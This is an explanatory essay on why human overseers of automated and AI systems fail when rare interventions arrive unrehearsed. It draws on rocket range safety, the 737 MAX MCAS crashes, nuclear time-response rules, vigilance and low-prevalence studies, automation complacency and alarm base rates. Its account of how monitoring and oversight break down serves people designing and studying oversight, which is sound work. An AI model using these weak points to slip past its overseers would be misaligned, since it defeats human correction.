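# Why rarely rehearsed human oversight fails under stress, and what drills and simulator training can do about it

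## The claim and the terms it uses

Human oversight means that people monitor an automated or AI system and have the duty and the power to correct or stop it. Airlines, nuclear plants and rocket ranges have relied on it for decades, and European law will soon require it for some uses of AI. Most days the overseer, the person with that duty, has nothing to correct. But on rare occasions, an overseer who has watched a system work for months or years must notice that it has stopped working and step in, sometimes within seconds. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have warned since at least the early 1980s that people will often do this badly unless they practise it.

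The flight safety officer at NASA's Wallops Flight Facility, on the Virginia coast, has a job of this kind. When a large rocket lifts off, the officer follows its path on displays and, if the rocket breaks the rules in the flight safety plan, sends the signal that destroys it. Scriber (2014), in *Why NASA Blew Up a Rocket Just After Launch*, wrote that destroying a healthy rocket wastes millions of dollars, while failing to destroy a faulty one can endanger people near the site. The officer gets few chances to learn. Null, Daiker and colleagues (2019), in *Human Systems Integration (HSI) for Safety-Critical Range Operations at Wallops Flight Facility*, found that in 2016 Wallops was launching only one or two rockets a year that carried a destruct system.

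On 28 October 2014, an explosion in the engines of an Antares cargo rocket cut its thrust about 15 seconds after it launched from Wallops. The rocket fell back, and according to NASA, safety staff sent the destruct command just before it hit the ground. The blast injured nobody. FlightGlobal reported an earlier destruct command at Wallops in August 2008, when officials destroyed an erratic sub-orbital rocket about 27 seconds after launch. The staff acted correctly in 2014, so the case is not evidence that overseers fail, but the six-year gap suggests how long an overseer may wait before having to act.

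### Who oversees, and what stepping in takes

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define AI oversight as deliberate work in which an organisation assigns people to monitor a system, trains them, and expects them to intervene when the risk calls for it. They judge its effectiveness by how much harm it prevents and warn that merely having an overseer can create an illusion of control. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists the powers an overseer must have, including overriding an output and halting the system with a stop button. Lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

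Overseers work in three ways. A live monitor watches the system while it runs, as the flight safety officer does. An approver sees a proposed action or output before it takes effect, like a radiologist who checks an AI-written report before signing it. An incident responder does other work until an alarm or a colleague alerts them. One person may hold more than one of these roles, but rare problems make each role hard in a different way: the monitor has too little to look at, the approver sees case after case that is fine, and the responder arrives without having followed events. Gaube and colleagues also count slower work as oversight, such as an engineer who tracks a model's accuracy over weeks and retrains it. That work doesn't require reacting within seconds, so the worry about unrehearsed emergencies mostly doesn't apply.

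An intervention is the overseer's act of correcting, taking over from or stopping the system. It takes four steps: notice that something is off, understand what it is, decide whether to step in, and act. Gaube and colleagues describe nearly the same loop, but with "assess risk" in place of understanding. Scriber reported that spotters at Wallops do the noticing in the first seconds of a rocket's flight, when trees and buildings interfere with the radar. They watch the rocket through wooden frames strung with wires and raise the alarm if it crosses behind a wire. The safety officers must then judge what the alarm means, weigh it against the flight rules, and send the command or hold back.

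An intervention succeeds only if every step does, so the steps' chances of success multiply. Suppose an overseer completes each of the four steps nine times in ten, and that the steps fail independently. The whole intervention then succeeds about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Training that made the last step perfect, so that the overseer always pressed the right button, would raise that figure only to 73%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters which steps a given kind of practice exercises.

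Instruction, in which the officer reads the flight rules or someone explains them, exercises none of the four steps directly. In a tabletop exercise, a group talks through its response to an invented incident. The group has to understand the incident and decide what to do, but whoever runs the session announces it, so nobody has to notice it, and nobody touches a control. In a drill, people perform the real actions, with or without warning. A simulator session uses a device or environment that reproduces the task closely enough to practise on without real consequences. All four steps can occur there, provided the instructor doesn't say beforehand what will fail. Drills and simulator sessions both count as rehearsal, which means carrying out the response instead of reading or hearing about it. A test measures whether a person or team meets a standard. A simulator session or a written exam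 can serve as a test, but a good exam mark is weak evidence that someone will act well with an alarm sounding.

### The argument in premises

Set out in order, the case for worrying about unrehearsed oversight runs as follows.

1. The interventions that matter most are rare.
2. Routine work does not exercise the skills they need.
3. Unused skills fade, and stress degrades what remains.
4. Organisations seldom rehearse these interventions under realistic pressure.
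5. So overseers will perform worse, when the moment comes, than their organisations assume.

The conclusion concerns the gap between how well overseers are expected to perform and how well they actually do. It is a serious problem for a safety plan that depends on overseers catching nearly all failures, but only a minor one for a plan that needs them to catch one in three.

The third premise involves two processes, skill decay and stress. Skill decay is the loss of a learned skill over a period without use, and it goes on for months before anyone needs the skill. Stress impairs performance when the skill is needed. Part of that impairment may come from startle, a brief, involuntary reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening event. Startle is distinct from surprise, which is a mismatch between what a person expected and what is happening that forces them to reinterpret the situation.

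The claim that organisations seldom rehearse is a generalisation. Rocket ranges do rehearse, but Null and colleagues found the practice loose when they watched simulated Antares launches at Wallops in October 2018. Duties changed depending on who was in the seat, and crew members used "copy", "roger" and "yeah" interchangeably. Wallops also had no dedicated training equipment, so crews practised on the system they used for launches. At Cape Canaveral, by contrast, crews told the team that they trained every month and followed a scripted pattern of communication. The claim can still hold in substance for an organisation that runs simulations regularly, if the practice lacks the discipline or the pressure of the real event.

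The claim that rehearsal can restore the performance the organisation assumed is a separate premise. It doesn't follow from the five lines above, and it is more contestable than they are. For it to hold, rehearsal must build the skill, the skill must last until the event, and it must carry over from practice to reality, which is known as transfer of training. Transfer may depend on fidelity, which is how closely a simulator matches the real task, in its physical detail or in the thinking it demands. The event must also resemble what people rehearsed in the ways that matter. Practice can even leave people worse off than before if it teaches them the wrong response, which is called negative training.

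Some of the shortfall may have causes other than a lack of skill. Drills will not help an overseer who lacks the authority to stop the system or never receives the information that would reveal the fault. Gaube and colleagues list authority, available information and expertise among the preconditions for successful oversight. Another reason for caution about training is that staff at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California told Null and colleagues that communication problems still occurred in abnormal events, despite a training programme they considered robust. This is one site's account of itself, and nobody knows how the same crews would have done without the training.

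### Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*

The argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates as much as possible, then leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

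In her account, an experienced operator who moves a process to a new level makes few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its target, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of timing and of how hard to push, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice again. When such a person takes over and the readings look odd, they can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction. They also take over when something is wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

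In her account, people also have trouble recalling knowledge they rarely use. They form a working understanding of a process only by using it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching alone does not provide this experience. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. She noted that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over at once has to act on very little information.

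Bainbridge considered monitoring itself close to hopeless. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone must notice when the alarm system fails, and people stop checking equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Later researchers call this automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. The problem is deeper when a computer makes decisions because human judgement is not good enough for them. The person who must say whether those decisions are acceptable has, in her words, "an impossible task", and it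 is hard to see how rehearsal could change that.

Her remedies depend on how much time there is. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. Where the process can run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For failures between these speeds, operators can "buy time" with responses they have practised until these need no thought, which takes frequent sessions on a high-fidelity simulator. Rocket ranges have since adopted automatic responses too, though for a different reason. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* quotes a safety chief at Cape Canaveral who wanted to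 replace the people who would turn a key to destroy a rocket, so that ranges could launch more often.

Bainbridge argued that a crude simulator is enough to teach the basic behavior of a process, but that fast, accurate reactions need practice on a faithful copy. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, and engineers may not know how the system would behave during a fault they can predict but that has never happened. She concluded that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies and give people practice at solving problems, because no set of written procedures covers every case. She remarked that it is ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

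She also saw that her argument doesn't apply to a plant with frequent alarms, because its operators get plenty of experience in their normal work. The most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may therefore need the most spending on training.

The paper reports no new experiment. Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies and her knowledge of industrial plants, so her points are best read as well-informed hypotheses, some better supported than others. They have remained relevant. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, examined case studies from three technology-dependent domains to identify where the ironies persisted. Gaube and colleagues now raise the same dilemma about AI, that relying on it may erode the expertise people need to oversee it.

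### Why so much of the evidence comes from aviation

A crew cannot switch off an aircraft when something fails in flight, so airlines have had strong reasons to study how well crews handle failures. Airlines are a standard example of a high-reliability organisation, one that runs hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. They make so many flights that researchers can study many cases of events that are rare for any one pilot. One such event is the rejected takeoff, in which the crew abandons a takeoff while still on the runway. The *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hosts, estimates that this happens once in every 3,000 takeoffs. At that rate, a short-haul pilot would meet one about every three years and a long-haul pilot one every thirty. The Dutch aerospace institute NLR puts the rate higher, at one in 1,800. Only about 2% of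 rejections begin above 120 knots, where most of the danger lies, so at the guide's rates even a short-haul pilot would need some 150 years of flying to meet one of those. Yet by the end of 2003 Western-built jets had made about 430 million takeoffs, and investigators had 97 accidents and serious incidents in which a crew tried to stop and ran off the end of the runway.

Aviation also has institutions that draw lessons from such cases. An industry and government group began studying rejected takeoffs in late 1990, and its work became the FAA's *Takeoff Safety Training Aid*. Pilots also report their own mishaps, which are printed in bulletins such as *CALLBACK*, from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. In one report, a captain described aborting a takeoff because a large bird did not leave the runway.

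Pilots routinely rehearse the rejected takeoff, but crews still make wrong decisions, according to *Rejected Take Offs* (2025), a briefing note from the pilots' association Air Pilots. In 55% of the 97 overruns it lists, the crew began to stop only after passing V1, the speed beyond which there may not be enough runway left to stop. In roughly half of the overruns, the aircraft could have continued the takeoff. Only about a fifth began with an engine failure or warning. The others began with burst tyres, strange noises, warning lights and, in one case, a cockpit window that came open. Since the list contains only attempts that ended badly, it can't show how many crews chose correctly because they had practised.

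## How safety plans count on human intervention

The gap between assumed and actual human performance is easiest to see in a safety case, the documented argument that a plant or an aircraft is safe enough to operate, because engineers write their assumptions down there. Where the argument relies on a person doing something, engineers say that they take "credit" for the action, as they would for a backup pump. They assume how long the person will take to respond and how likely the person is to get it wrong. Both figures affect how many sensors, alarms and automatic protections the designers think they need. If the figures are too optimistic, the plant or aircraft may have too little protection, and nobody may find out until someone has to act.

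### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a version of Boeing's 737 airliner with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the wings met the oncoming air at a steep angle. To offset this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. A reading from a single sensor could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would act again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a steep angle.

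Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. Accounts differ on how quickly it assumed pilots would respond. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing expected crews to deal with the malfunction within three seconds. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote in 2020 that federal guidelines assume four seconds.

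The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the rest of Boeing's reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would trim away the extra force at once and follow the memorised procedure. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. Based on these assumptions, Boeing rated the malfunction "major", two steps below "catastrophic". A higher rating would have triggered a more rigorous analysis.

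Boeing tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that would have caused the movement, and the NTSB found that the tests included none of the other warnings such a reading would have set off. Indonesian investigators, quoted by AirInsight, also objected that the tests never let the stabiliser travel to MCAS's full limit of 2.5 degrees. Boeing had told the NTSB that its assessment covered movement to that limit.

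Boeing also had an early sign that the assumed time was too short. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and judged the condition "catastrophic". Fortune (2020) quoted a November 2012 email in which one employee told another that "the reaction time was long". Boeing recorded the result in six internal reports over several years, according to CBS News, but told neither the FAA nor its customers, and no rule required it to. One slow response doesn't establish an average, but it was a good reason to test more crews.

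Both accident flights involved a false reading from the sensor on the captain's side. Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018. As its nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off and kept going. Other alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it back up and MCAS pushed it down again, a cycle that repeated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the final few movements, and all 189 people on board died.

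A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before and landed safely. According to the House Committee staff, a third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. So the response Boeing counted on was possible, but the crew managed it only after several activations and with the third pilot's help.

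On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the first nose-down movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain used the trim switches about three seconds after it ended. He may have pulled on the column before that, as the Lion Air crew did. The Indonesian investigators thought it understandable that the Lion Air crew were slower to trim. The Ethiopian crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the procedure required. By then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had switched the trim motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

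The NTSB, working from preliminary accident reports, concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of many alerts at once. In seven recommendations to the FAA, it said that Boeing and other airliner makers should review every case in which they had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, consider all the alerts that might accompany the failure, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might respond differently. It said the FAA should develop sound methods for testing such assumptions, write them into its rules and notify foreign regulators. The FAA should also set standards for cockpit systems that show a crew which action to take first, and then require such systems.

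The FAA relied on a similar assumption even after the first crash. In November 2018 it issued an emergency directive telling pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that moves without command. AIN (2019) reported that Peter DeFazio, the House committee's chair, later said the FAA had judged that 99 in 100 crews could comply and react within 10 seconds. The second crash came four months after the directive. An FAA office began a review in January 2019 but never finished it. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the draft review found that Boeing had met every certification requirement but implied that the assumptions about reaction time were faulty.

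More practice of the existing procedure might not have been enough. The FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Most crews first heard of the system in November 2018, so they could not have rehearsed its failure before then. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the signs of this failure differed significantly from those of a runaway stabiliser. A crew that had drilled the runaway stabiliser procedure would still have had to work out that it applied.

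### Putting a probability on human error

The FAA's 99 in 100 amounts to a human error probability of 0.01. Nuclear engineers estimate such probabilities using human reliability analysis. Aviation lacked an equivalent for a long time. The NTSB cites a joint 2002 study by the FAA and industry that found no available method for evaluating the probability of human error with a particular design. FAA guidance instead let manufacturers assume the correct human response.

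One widely used nuclear method is SPAR-H, short for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis, which the report NUREG/CR-6883 sets out. As Boring and Blackman of Idaho National Laboratory describe it, the analyst starts with a fixed base rate, which differs between thinking tasks, such as diagnosis, and physical actions. The analyst then multiplies it by eight factors for the conditions, among them the time available, stress and training:

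error probability = base rate × factor 1 × factor 2 × … × factor 8

A factor of 1 means normal conditions. A larger factor means the conditions make error more likely, and some factors can fall below 1 when conditions are unusually good.

Suppose a diagnosis has a base error rate of 0.01 and stress doubles the chance of error. In this example, a well-trained operator has a training factor of 0.5, a barely trained one has a factor of 10, and all other factors are 1. The well-trained operator then fails 1% of the time (0.01 × 2 × 0.5) and the barely trained one 20% (0.01 × 2 × 10). If a severe shortage of time also multiplies the chance of error by 10, these figures rise to 10% and an impossible 200%. One remedy is to multiply the odds of failure instead of the probability, which gives about 9% and 67%.

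The first pair of results differs twentyfold because the analyst used training multipliers that differ twentyfold. The calculation assumes this benefit from training, so it is not evidence that training has that effect. The results also depend on the accuracy of the multipliers. Boring and Blackman call SPAR-H reliable and easy to use, but they also point to gaps in how its source documents explain the multipliers.

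Simulators can partly check estimates of human error. An international study compared the predictions of several methods with the performance of crews in a simulator, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report on its lessons describes both strengths and weaknesses in the methods. Such comparisons can show whether a method rates hard tasks as harder than easy ones, but they can't confirm small probabilities. If 20 crews all succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A claim of 1 in 100 would need about 300 successes in a row. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 for a rare emergency therefore depends mostly on judgement. NRC staff have since developed another method, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022) describe in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*.

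### Designs that need people less

If people are unreliable in the first minutes of an emergency, designers can give them more practice or build systems that don't need them then. In *Item B-17*, NRC analysts considered in 1982 whether to make plants automate more of the safety actions that operators performed by hand. They assumed that trained and practised operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the highly stressed early period and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. On those figures, automating an early action would make failure a hundred times less likely. The analysts estimated the total cost to the industry and the NRC at $72 million, but warned that a closer analysis could shift the balance of benefit and cost by a factor of 10 to 100 either way.

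In 2000 the NRC closed the question without adding any requirement, because it judged that better training, plant-specific simulators, improved emergency procedures and a safety study of every plant had dealt with the concern. In effect, it accepted operator practice as part of a substitute for automation, though the page does not give a measurement of how much operators' failure rate had fallen.

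Nuclear designers also follow rules about time. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), known as ANS-58.8, set time requirements that an operator's action had to meet before designers could count on it. If an action didn't meet them, designers had to automate the protection or redesign the system. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a General Electric paper, the rules were simple and deliberately cautious, with built-in margins, so that engineers could apply them early in a design. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how plants validate and keep track of the times they claim for operator actions.

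Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains the best-known version, the 30-minute rule, in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). When a fault develops quickly, safety systems should start by themselves and keep the plant safe for about half an hour without help. The clock starts when the control room learns that the plant needs the safety system. Designers may count on a manual action only after 30 minutes have passed, or later still if the crew would need longer to work out what is wrong. The action must then be complete before the last moment at which it would still help:

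the longer of 30 minutes and the diagnosis time + time to act < deadline

Suppose a crew needs 12 minutes to diagnose a fault and five to act, and the deadline is 45 minutes. The designer must still assume that the crew starts acting at 30 minutes and finishes at 35, which leaves 10 to spare. If the diagnosis takes 42 minutes, the crew finishes at 47 and the design fails the test.

ONR's 30-minute rule is based on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms without yet understanding the situation. ONR did not derive the figure from measurements of how long operators need. Operators may act sooner, including by starting a safety system, but the design should prevent them from turning off one that is responding correctly. European regulators also let a plant rely on operator action within the first 30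 minutes if its owner can justify it, but they then expect crews to rehearse the procedure regularly in a full-scope simulator.

A person may need less than half an hour to intervene if stopping is always safe. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who is already at the controls, faces only a few clear faults and can make the load safe by stopping. Engineers say such a machine has a safe state, and Bainbridge's advice to let the machine shut itself down suits it well.

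An aircraft in flight has no such state. Flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, so a rule that pilots need not act for half an hour would have been meaningless. The cutout switches stopped MCAS but left the crew with an aircraft that was hard to hold level. MCAS was itself an automatic response, and it did harm by acting as designed on a false reading. Taking work away from people helps only if the automatic system has sound information and a safe action to take. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing worked on extra layers of protection in the software and on new procedures and training for pilots.

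ONR does not apply the 30-minute rule to severe accidents, which go beyond the faults that a nuclear plant's safety systems must handle. Operators may have to act early in these accidents, yet their only experience of them comes from emergency exercises and perhaps some sessions on simulators that model them poorly. ONR tells its inspectors to treat claims about early action with "considerable caution". If the owner cannot support such a claim, ONR expects changes to the plant or how it is run, so that safety no longer depends on that action.

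## Noticing failures that almost never happen

The 30 minutes in ONR's rule start only when control room staff learn that the plant needs its safety system. In many other jobs no alarm alerts the overseer, who has to spot the failure in a stream of readings, images or text that is nearly always fine. Psychologists have found three separate reasons why people miss such failures. Attention fades over a long watch, people are slower to report things they hardly ever see, and they check a machine less once they rely on it. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

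### The vigilance decrement

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the aim was to find the best shift length. Mackworth had people watch a six-inch pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps. The pointer occasionally skipped a position, and the watcher had to press a Morse key when it did, according to Millisecond's *Mackworth Clock Vigilance Test*. The session lasted two hours, with about 12 skips in each half hour. Watchers missed about 16% of the skips in the first half hour and 26% in the second, and after that the miss rate rose only slightly.

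*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of such research, describes the effect as a falling chance of detecting brief targets as time on task increases. A skipped step is over in a second, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss it, whereas someone checking an AI-written report can look for as long as they like. Shorter watches are a more obvious remedy than rehearsal, because Mackworth's watchers already knew what to look for and what to do.

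*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) points out that a falling detection rate is not enough to tell whether the watcher has become worse at distinguishing a signal from its absence or merely more reluctant to respond.

### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Signal detection theory separates the two. Take an airport screener who looks at an X-ray of a bag and has a few seconds to pass it or send it for a search. If the bag holds a weapon, flagging it is a hit and passing it is a miss. If the bag is harmless, flagging it is a false alarm and passing it is a correct rejection. Two numbers then summarise the screener's performance:

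sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity measures how well the screener tells dangerous bags from harmless ones. The criterion measures how much evidence they want before flagging a bag, and a positive value means they lean towards passing it. A screener whose criterion rises will miss more weapons and stop fewer innocent passengers, even if their sensitivity stays the same.

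### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping, see-through pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one. When only one display in a hundred did, they missed 30% and gave up sooner. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it occurs when people can study each picture for as long as they want.

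Some of these misses may be slips of the hand. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a study of planted test cases, notes that people who repeatedly answer "absent" can get into the habit of pressing that key too soon. That explanation is less likely for the working radiologists whom Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) studied in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal screening work of 14 specialists at a hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Six of the 14 later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer.

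The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their daily work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible to people with this training. False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be chance. These rates give a criterion of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, which means the radiologists were more willing to report a cancer when cancers were common. Their calculated sensitivity was also higher in the laboratory, at 1.8 compared with 1.4 in the clinic.

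The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain it, since radiologists should try harder when they think a patient's health is at stake. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity shifted people's criterion, making them much more reluctant to report a target, but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true shift may be smaller than the pooled estimate.

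*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) shows that the effect occurs in airport screeners too. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners checked five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many weapons. They did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where weapons were rare again. This was an early hint that practice with frequent targets might help.

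How often people miss a target also seems to depend on how rare that particular kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An overseer who often catches one kind of AI error may still be poor at catching a rarer kind.

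### Automation complacency

Complacency arises when a machine does the checking and a person is supposed to check the machine. The standard experiment is in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers at a simple flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The volunteers had to catch any malfunctions the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant at either 56% or 88% for some volunteers, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for the others. Volunteers caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and about 82% when it changed.

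Even at its best the system missed one malfunction in eight, so these failures were not rare. They were also not hard to see, since volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them. Volunteers with other tasks seem to have moved their attention to those tasks once the automation had become predictable. Up to a point, that may be a sensible use of limited attention.

Missing a rare failure can be fatal. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian. The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and police said the crash would have been "entirely avoidable" if the person at the wheel had been watching the road.

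People who check written AI advice have a similar problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, against 85% for the doctors with unaltered advice. All 44 had taken 20 hours of training in AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. The study had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course helped, but wrong advice still lowered the scores of doctors who had taken it. Errors were also far more common in this trial than they would be in a good system, and the work on rare targets suggests that people would miss a larger share of errors if they were rarer.

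Gaube and colleagues add that employers can make the problem worse with productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly. They also warn that even when an AI system explains its output, an overseer may not understand it or step in reliably.

### Why most alarms are false

If people are poor at watching, an organisation can have software watch and call a person when something looks wrong. But when failures are rare, even a good alarm is usually false. Suppose that one case in 1,000 is a failure, that the alarm catches 90% of failures, and that it goes off by mistake in 1% of the cases that are fine. In 100,000 cases:

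- 100 are failures, and the alarm catches 90 of them.
- 99,900 are fine, and the alarm goes off in 999 of them.
- The overseer gets 1,089 alarms, of which 90 are real, or about one in 12.

Detecting more of the failures would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the alarm caught every failure, only one alarm in 11 would be real. To make half of the alarms real, the designers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.09%.

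There is a 42% chance that the overseer's first ten alarms are all false. The overseer learns from experience, correctly, that any given alarm is probably false. Because investigating each one takes time and stopping the system needlessly causes problems of its own, they may begin to dismiss alarms after a glance. If they dismiss half without a proper look, the alarm and the overseer together catch 45% of failures instead of 90%.

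People may discount alarms even more than that. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, found that for about nine in ten participants, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true. The least reliable alarms were true 25% of the time, so applying the pattern to an alarm that is right one time in 12 is a guess. If it held, the overseer would respond to one alarm in 12 and catch about 7% of the failures. A safety case that assumed 90% would be caught, because the alarm detects that many, would be wrong by a factor of 12.

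### Planting threats in baggage X-rays

If people miss targets because they expect none, one remedy is to give them more to find. Many countries require airports to do this through threat image projection (TIP), which adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who flags the bag learns at once that the threat was artificial. Airports record how many of these images each screener catches. Under EU rules, a screener who falls below a set minimum must retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

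Laboratory work supports the idea, within limits. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T. In some sessions they mixed 50 extra displays, each containing a T, into 250 ordinary ones, and told the students afterwards where the letter had been. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without raising more false alarms.

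Students in another of these experiments looked for either a T or an O. When every planted display had the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a later experiment, 80% of the planted displays had one letter and 20% had the other. The detection rate rose from 71% to 79% for the common letter and from 67% to 70% for the less common one, though the smaller rise could be chance. Eye tracking suggested that planting a letter drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled it. Planted errors may therefore not prepare overseers for failures that nobody has foreseen. Becker and colleagues think that planting guns, knives and bombs together might improve the search for weapons in general, but nobody has shown this.

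Feedback can make people more or less willing to report rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report them when told the right answer after every case, perhaps because the answer was nearly always that no target was present. In the planted displays, the feedback always concerned a target that was present. An employer who wants overseers to stay alert should therefore be careful about confirming every uneventful case.

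Students searching for letters are doing a very different task from airport screeners, and the artificial threats shown to screeners can look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images containing such threats from a European airport. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic because the item sat at an odd angle, seemed to pass through another object, or was somewhere they thought no terrorist would put it. They judged 65% unrealistic when the item was among loose things in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag, so airports could make the images more realistic by placing more of the artificial threats in bags.

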